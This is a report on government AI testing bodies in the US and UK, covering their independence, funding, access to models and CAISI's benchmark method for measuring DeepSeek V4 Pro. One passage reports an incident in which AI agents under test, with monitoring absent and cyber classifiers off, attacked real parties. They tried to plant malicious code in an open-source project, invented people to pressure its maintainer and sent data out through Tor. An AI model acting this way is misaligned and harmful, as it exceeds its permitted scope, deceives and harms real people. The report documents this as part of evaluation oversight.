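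Paying testers from a shared fund breaks the tie between a tester and a particular client, but it doesn't make the tester independent of the industry, which provides most of the money. If five developers all disliked a certain kind of test, they could press the fund to drop it, or they could stop contributing. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent but industry-led body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. His plan raises a similar concern. Rotating testers also offers little protection. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could work for the same factory, and auditors there still filed false reports on a large scale.

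The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining industry money with government oversight. Developers that chose to join would pay a fee. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so developers would no longer select their own auditors. This proposal is the closest of these to the Gujarat reform because it includes both central payment and an outside party that assigns the auditor. The Gujarat trial also included backchecks and pay for accuracy, so it can't show how well the two measures work without them.

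Voluntary membership is the plan's weak point. In Gujarat, the authorities could close a factory that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted none in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest factories under the old rules were especially likely not to submit one. A developer that expected a bad result could decline to join the clearinghouse, and would join only if membership brought something valuable, such as eligibility for government contracts.

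### Whether the government is disinterested

All four arrangements reduce the developer's influence over its evaluator. Three of them replace it with government influence, which is an improvement only if the government has a smaller stake in the results than the developer does.

Governments have their own interests in AI, such as helping domestic companies win foreign customers. The Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of it for that reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Governments also buy AI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). The same article reports that President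 Trump was considering government stakes in AI firms. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money if its own tester published results that lowered the developer's value.

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones, and found that the American models did better on almost every benchmark. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But according to MeriTalk, CAISI called the results preliminary, warned that its measurements had known limitations, and said it was not claiming that any model was better overall.

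Lutnick used the scores to promote one side. That doesn't make them wrong, and DeepSeek's models may well have been worse, but his remarks could make the next report harder to write. If CAISI later found that a Chinese model resisted misuse better than its American rivals, it would be contradicting the head of its own department.

Companies also came to have money at stake in such findings. In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models, which American companies were increasingly adopting because they were cheaper. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, objected that a ban would mainly benefit large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A public tester's verdict on Chinese models could therefore affect which American companies lose business, even if the testers have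 no view on trade.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the director of CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later. Some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Transformer also reported that hostility to the company was part of the reason.

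A government can have a sound reason to worry about a director who comes from a company the agency tests, and Koivula and Tlaie share that worry. The usual remedy is to make the director sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. But if the government removes a director because it is in a dispute with that employer, the remaining staff learn that they can lose their jobs over a connection with the wrong company. They might also become reluctant to publish a result that favors Anthropic, or be tempted to look harder for one that doesn't.

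Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned after three months. The administration did not explain why. The head of NIST then began running the center on an interim basis.

While Fall was in charge, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its most advanced models, citing national security. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that its work had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the matter instead. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after almost three weeks. If anything, the government ignored its tester, which is a different problem from dictating the tester's findings.

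White House control over CAISI grew during 2026. In May, White House officials had the center take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and in June they told it to stop publishing its assessments. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The White House attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier.

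In November two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The article described no case in which anyone had changed a finding, so the evidence so far concerns only who can give the testers instructions.

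Evaluators do benefit from being close to power. CAISI's small part in the dispute over Anthropic's models fits Whittlestone and Clark's warning about weak links to decision-makers. In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential than its American counterpart. An evaluator can brief a prime minister regularly and stay independent as long as the prime minister can't change its report.

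Older and larger agencies have faced similar pressure. In June 2020 the White House placed two political appointees without public health experience at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, to watch its director and scientists. The Associated Press could not establish how far they had affected the agency's work (*White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*), but the White House had already shelved the agency's detailed advice on reopening during the coronavirus pandemic. A long scientific record evidently doesn't protect an agency from political pressure when its leaders answer to the president.

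### Safeguards against political direction

National statistics offices have dealt with this problem for decades. Ministers would like good unemployment figures in an election year, but the figures are useful only if people believe them. A 2007 law in Britain created a statistics authority that reports to Parliament instead of to a minister. Statisticians decide what to publish and announce the date in advance, so a minister can't hold back bad news without the public noticing. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics also stopped routinely showing ministers its figures before publication. The authority writes publicly to politicians who misuse statistics.

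An AI evaluator could adopt most of these rules. For example, it could announce that it will report on every major model within 60 days of release, and it could let its scientists approve the text. Secret findings would be exempt, but the evaluator could still announce that it had completed a test. It could also issue a correction if a minister turned a cautious comparison into a claim of national dominance.

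Fixed terms for directors are a more doubtful protection, at least in the United States. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, with more than two years left in her term. A term protects its holder only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. The Federation of American Scientists expects two Supreme Court rulings to weaken independent agencies in any case. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. Partly for this reason, the federation wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

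Congress could shield the evaluator from presidential control by making it part of the legislature. The president can't dismiss the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office and serves a single 15-year term. But an evaluator in the legislature would have weaker ties to the security agencies whose help it needs to judge threats such as biological weapons.

Writing CAISI into law would be a smaller step. No statute sets out its current duties, so an administration can reassign them at will. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June 2026, would make the center permanent and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer reports that lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department. The Defense Department would be an odd choice for a neutral tester, given its dispute with Anthropic.

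A statute protects an agency's existence better than its income. In the United States, a law that authorizes spending usually doesn't provide the money, which Congress must approve separately each year. A levy on developers, fixed by law, would avoid the annual vote. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, is funded by a similar fee, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission still removed its chairman in 2021. Secure funding lets an evaluator keep working after it displeases a politician, but it doesn't protect the evaluator's leaders from being removed.

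Backchecks would also help, because they make a false report risky for whoever orders it. The British and American testing bodies have already agreed to share research and model testing. If each regularly repeated a sample of the other's tests and could publish the comparison, an official in Washington who wanted to soften a result would also run the risk that the London testers' findings would contradict it.

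## What governments spend and how they obtain access to models

Britain spends several times as much as the United States on testing AI models, even though American companies build most of the leading ones. Britain's testing institute has used the money to hire specialists, build tests and publish many findings. But no British law yet requires developers to hand over unreleased models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their unreleased models from British testers until American officials had examined them.

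### The budgets

The AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025), the science department that then ran the institute, planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing operations. After the prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department would need 12 months to get going, or about three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. The institute does not seem to have lost money in the reorganization. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year.

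CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also draws on a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, described in the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. Transformer counts the loan as $5 million a year, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. It puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) shows a far wider gap, £360 million against $10 million, but the British figure evidently covers several years and the American figure only one.

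Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said the sum was too small for the duties the bill gives the center. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know how much the center would need. He also faced a House rule that keeps bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which Transformer reports was $20 million. Obernolte had already included $100 million a year in a much broader draft that he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan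 ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

H.R. 9363 appears not to have advanced beyond the committee vote by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, has said she would have supported the larger sum. But the partnership behind that sum may not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking another AI bill she had written with Obernolte and might advance it without him. Any sum Congress authorizes would still need a separate appropriation.

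| Body and item | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, budget | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $88 million) | DSIT |
| UK AISI, planned budget | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year (about $80 million) | DSIT |
| UK AISI, additional funding | Announced October 2026 | £120 million in total (about $160 million) | AFP |
| CAISI, appropriation | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | FedScoop |
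| CAISI, loan | From July 2024 | $10 million in total | Technology Modernization Fund |
| CAISI, proposed in H.R. 9363 | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Roll Call |
| CAISI, proposed in the Great American AI Act | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100 million a year | FedScoop |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate of its needs | No fixed period | About $100 million a year | FedScoop |

Developers have far larger budgets. Koivula and Tlaie's estimates for their pooled fund imply that each top company's capital spending on AI was between $20 billion and $100 billion in 2025. The British institute's budget was less than 0.5% of even the lower figure, and CAISI's appropriation was 0.05% of it. Capital spending goes mostly to data centers, so the comparison indicates scale but not how much testing would be enough.

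### What the money buys

Specialists are the hardest resource for governments to obtain. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2026, according to DSIT (2026), and Transformer reports that its total staff is more than three times CAISI's. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and The New York Times found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some also give up investments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was approaching a possible valuation of $900 billion.

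Paying a hundred people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of the institute's 2025/26 budget. More money would let the institute hire more people, but it would not make the jobs more attractive unless the government also raised the limit on pay. American officials face the same difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which suggests he expects them to stay only temporarily. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

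Testers also need computing power. The British institute, AISI, says it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, far more than it could buy from its own budget. AISI found that AI agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. An evaluator that stops a test early to save money may therefore conclude that a model is less dangerous than it is.

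Some of the money pays for building tests. In one of the institute's simulations, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute has also offered outsiders a bounty for new evaluations and set aside more than £15 million for research grants.

Secure facilities became a more pressing expense in July 2026, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. The institute ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused to accept it.

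The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no system to monitor their actions live. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. A tester without its own security team might have learned of the attack from the victims.

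Governments can also accept help in kind. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the October Budget included £165 million for a separate biosecurity program, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies may contribute more than taxpayers. That matters less for a program that tracks biological threats than it would for one that evaluates the companies' models.

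### What the two bodies have produced

Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. DSIT credits the British institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models. The first figure counts evaluations and the second counts models, and CAISI could have evaluated one model several times. The number of evaluations also doesn't reflect their depth, since a quick check of one ability counts the same as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards.

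According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. British testers have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have examined. In the spring of 2026, they needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

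The British institute, AISI, also produces work that other testers can use, including its free Inspect software and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report draws on two years of testing to show how fast models are improving. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

Money probably explains part of the difference, since finding holes in safeguards takes many hours of skilled work. But CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, and the White House stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026, so outsiders see less of its work. The British institute keeps much of its research private too. Transformer rates CAISI's staff among the strongest technical experts in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as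 intended. CAISI's thin public record may be due as much to limits on what it can publish as to its budget.

### How testers get a model

Access starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the government evaluator. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release and to do joint research. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. NIST also said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions. The government soon took the announcement off its website, but the cooperation seems to have continued. After CAISI's director resigned that summer, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies among those working with the center.

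The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may be unfinished. In 2025, for example, the British institute tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, meaning a copy saved during development. Any further training may fix a weakness that testers found or introduce a new one. Testers can check for such changes by repeating their tests on the released version.

The evaluators and the developer then agree on which safeguards to switch off. A model may be able to do things it refuses to do, so developers often give CAISI models with reduced or missing safeguards. The British institute can turn off developers' "cyber classifiers", filters that block dangerous hacking activity, and had done so in the July tests that went wrong. Evaluators also need a version with the safeguards switched on, as the public will encounter them, to test the safeguards themselves, so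 they can find out less if a developer supplies only one version.

How much else developers reveal is less clear. AISI says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Without those details, testers would struggle to tell whether a model had seen their questions during training.

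Testing before release ends when the developer releases the model, so the developer largely controls how long it lasts. NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions no minimum period, and the White House order of June 2026 asks for no more than 30 days. A short test tends to make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are. Breaking through them is a clear result, but a team that fails to do so in six hours cannot say what an attacker might do with sixty.

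The testers report their findings to the developer, and the British institute also shares some with security agencies. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. CAISI describes any changes companies make as "voluntary product improvements". If testers find a serious flaw a week before launch, the developer can fix it, delay the launch or release the model anyway.

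### The dispute over British access

In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That same month, the US government temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models.

On September 1 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the British institute did not get the model, the first time it had missed the chance to test an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic said that only a set of American organizations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. British officials worried about a broader protectionist shift,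 but at first the problem seemed confined to one company. According to Mint, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed it the next day. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered these models.

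An American official said the government wanted to protect its own systems before partners received the models. This is a reasonable concern about a model that can find unknown flaws in software. The official also said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies", which is an argument about who should get access first and would apply even to a harmless model.

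The White House had formally asked only for a delay, but a delay can still leave British testers no time to examine a model before its public release. This would happen if American testers took three weeks and the company released the model the day after they finished. After the release, British testers can still open an ordinary account and test the model with its safeguards on. They could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because no organization outside the United States had access.

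On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. Narayan partly credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

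Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported White House request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. So the announcement did not show that British testers had received Mythos 5.1 or any other model from those two companies. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

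The powers that the British government sought later in October could make it harder for developers to refuse, but they would not bind the White House. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and Britain ordered the company to hand it over, the company would have to defy one of them. The two countries' testing bodies could avoid that conflict by sharing results under their existing agreement. But Britain would then rely on an American center with about a sixth of its own institute's budget, and British testers could not check the center's findings until they had the model.

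## How a government test becomes a finding

Government evaluators can get access to open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, anyone could download its trained parameters, so CAISI could run the model on cloud servers. On May 1 CAISI (2026) published its main finding, that V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the American frontier. To reach that number, CAISI had to choose tests, set the conditions, combine the scores and convert the result into time, and different choices could have changed the answer.

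### Nine tests in five areas

CAISI used nine benchmarks:

- Cybersecurity: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.
- Software engineering: SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported problems in real open-source projects, and PortBench, in which it rewrites a working tool in another programming language.
- Natural sciences: FrontierScience, which has olympiad and PhD-level problems, and GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice questions for specialists.
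- Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2, a set of pattern puzzles.
- Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025, all based on advanced high school competitions.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 were the two held-out tests. CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks private. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which a limited number of outsiders may have seen. OpenAI, whose models were part of the comparison, developed two of the public tests, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified.

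CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including maximum reasoning. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so CAISI confirmed that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This is a good check for question-and-answer tests but a weaker one for long tasks, where the result also depends on the software that lets a model use tools.

For the long tasks, CAISI used the standard agent software in Inspect, the British institute's free toolkit. It limited each model to one million "weighted" tokens on PortBench and the hacking test, and to half that on SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the weights as 100% for output, 23% for unique input and 2% for total input. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 5 million,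 of which 500,000 are unique, uses 315,000 weighted tokens.

### The scores

| Area | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
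| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All areas | Combined rating | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It did much worse on hacking, PortBench and the pattern puzzles. The contrast is clearest in the two software tests, where V4 Pro was 7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the public test but 34 points behind on the private one.

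Contamination could explain that difference, since V4 Pro may have seen the public test's questions or answers in training. But its largest deficit, 39 points, was on the hacking test, which is also public. Some of the public tests may also have become too easy to distinguish the models, since every model in the table scored at least 90% in mathematics.

DeepSeek's own report featured benchmarks on which V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But the company still put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

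### The cost comparison

CAISI also asked whether V4 Pro was good value. To find an American model for comparison, it ruled out any that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

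CAISI compared the full cost of completing a task, and counted only tasks that both models solved. Token prices alone would have been hard to interpret. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $4.50, but DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input and about a fifth as much for stored input. An agent that keeps rereading the same files would benefit from the low price for stored input, while a model answering short questions would not.

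### Item response theory

To measure ability, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and places both on one scale. A simple average of the nine scores would be a poor measure because it counts every two-point gain equally, even though going from 95% to 97% on an easy mathematics test may mean less than going from 40% to 42% on a hard hacking test.

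*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common version with two parameters for each question. The probability P that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The constant e is about 2.718.

If a = 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher, and a 27% chance when it is one unit lower. If a = 2, the question separates models more sharply, and a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance. If a = 0, every model has a 50% chance, so the question provides no information about ability.

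Nobody can directly observe a model's ability, θ, or a task's difficulty, b. The testers start with a large grid showing which model passed which task, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high difficulty, and a model that passes many such tasks gets a high ability. The method can also work with missing results. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its overall score from those.

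CAISI used a version of the formula that gives every question the same discrimination. It chose this version because it was simpler and predicted results well. The drawback is that a badly written question, which strong and weak models fail equally often, looks like a very hard one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that the method can also flag odd results, such as a model that fails easy questions but passes much harder ones. Memorizing some of the hard answers could cause that pattern.

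The combined ratings in the table use a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI fitted its statistical model to 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models, giving equal weight to the five areas and to each benchmark within an area. Of the nine current benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one in its area, so it may have counted for as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Using a single rating also means assuming that AI models differ mainly in one general ability. V4 Pro's strong mathematics results and weak hacking results don't fit that assumption very well.

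Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, uses CAISI's work as an example of good design because it combines this method with fixed software, controlled token budgets and cost measurement. But Costa also cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made the estimates unstable. Thirty-five models is a small sample, and models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in work published by NIST, use related statistical models to estimate each question's difficulty and how much different factors contribute to variation in scores.

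### From ability to months

To convert a gap in ability into time, testers need to know how fast the best models are improving. If the best American models gain 0.1 units of ability a month, a model 0.8 units behind is eight months behind. If the rate doubles to 0.2 units a month, the same gap equals four months.

Another way is to find an earlier American model with the same ability and count the months since its release. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

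The two methods agree only when progress is steady, and here it was not. If GPT-5 stood near V4 Pro's rating of 800, American models gained about 200 points in the six months up to Opus 4.6, or 33 points a month. GPT-5.5 then added 261 points in about two months. At the earlier pace, V4 Pro would take about 14 months to close its 460-point gap with GPT-5.5. The eight-month figure is therefore how long American companies had had a model as good as V4 Pro, and it does not predict when DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5.

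CAISI also counted only publicly released models. Anthropic had restricted access to its more capable Mythos Preview that April, so V4 Pro trailed the best existing model by more than it trailed the best publicly available one.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant one. It added that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The Commerce Secretary's triumphant comments on CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report did not ease that suspicion.

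The two charts could differ without any bias, partly because they use different tests and scales. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50% on a test and an American one scores 60%. A year later they score 90% and 96%. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, but the American model's odds of answering correctly have grown from 1.5 times the Chinese model's to about 2.7 times. Costa found that the apparent relationship between scores on two versions of a general knowledge test also changed with the scale.

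The private tests are a more serious problem, because an outsider who doubts the result can't rerun PortBench, and the finding seems to depend heavily on tests like it. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) published scores for GPT-5 in a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Four of the benchmarks in that report also appear in the V4 Pro report, and V4 Pro beat GPT-5's earlier score on all four. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5 scored 63%. This comparison is rough, because CAISI may have changed its settings between the reports. Even so, if V4 Pro is only as good as GPT-5 overall, its results on the other tests must have lowered its overall rating.

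CAISI uses private tests because models can't have trained on them. It also says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. That safeguard is important, but readers have to take CAISI's word for it unless it publishes a dated list before testing begins. CAISI promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and of its statistical method.

CAISI could go further and publish which models passed each numbered task without revealing the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends releasing results in this detail so that researchers can look for flawed questions and signs of contamination. With these results for PortBench, outsiders could also refit CAISI's statistical model and see how much the lag changes when they drop a test, though they still could not tell whether PortBench's tasks were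 fair.

The choice of comparison models is open to criticism too. CAISI based its cost finding on a comparison with one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It explained how it filtered the models, but it used public benchmarks, on which V4 Pro did unusually well. A filter based on all nine tests might have admitted weaker American models, some of them perhaps cheaper. If so, CAISI's choice made V4 Pro look like better value, which one would not expect from an agency trying to discredit it.

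If the frontier rose from about 800 to 1260 in eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month on average, so V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. Changing the tests could easily move the estimate by more than that.

### The British estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, Britain's AISI published its own estimate, which covered only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, whose parameters stay private. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

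The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. The institute gave each model five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on a whole network, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The institute considers the second comparison weaker because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

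These figures need not conflict with CAISI's eight months. CAISI measured one model across five areas, while the British range covers one area and both its ends come from a newer model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 itself, it also found hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the two governments agreed closely when they tested the same model on the same kind of task. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

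They also roughly agreed about V4 Pro. The British institute found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. In the network simulation, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when new.

Private estimates of the gap tend to be shorter. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reported in December that Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, matched open models to earlier closed ones on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index and found lags of mostly two to six months.

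| Source | Model | What the tests covered | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five areas | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four areas | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
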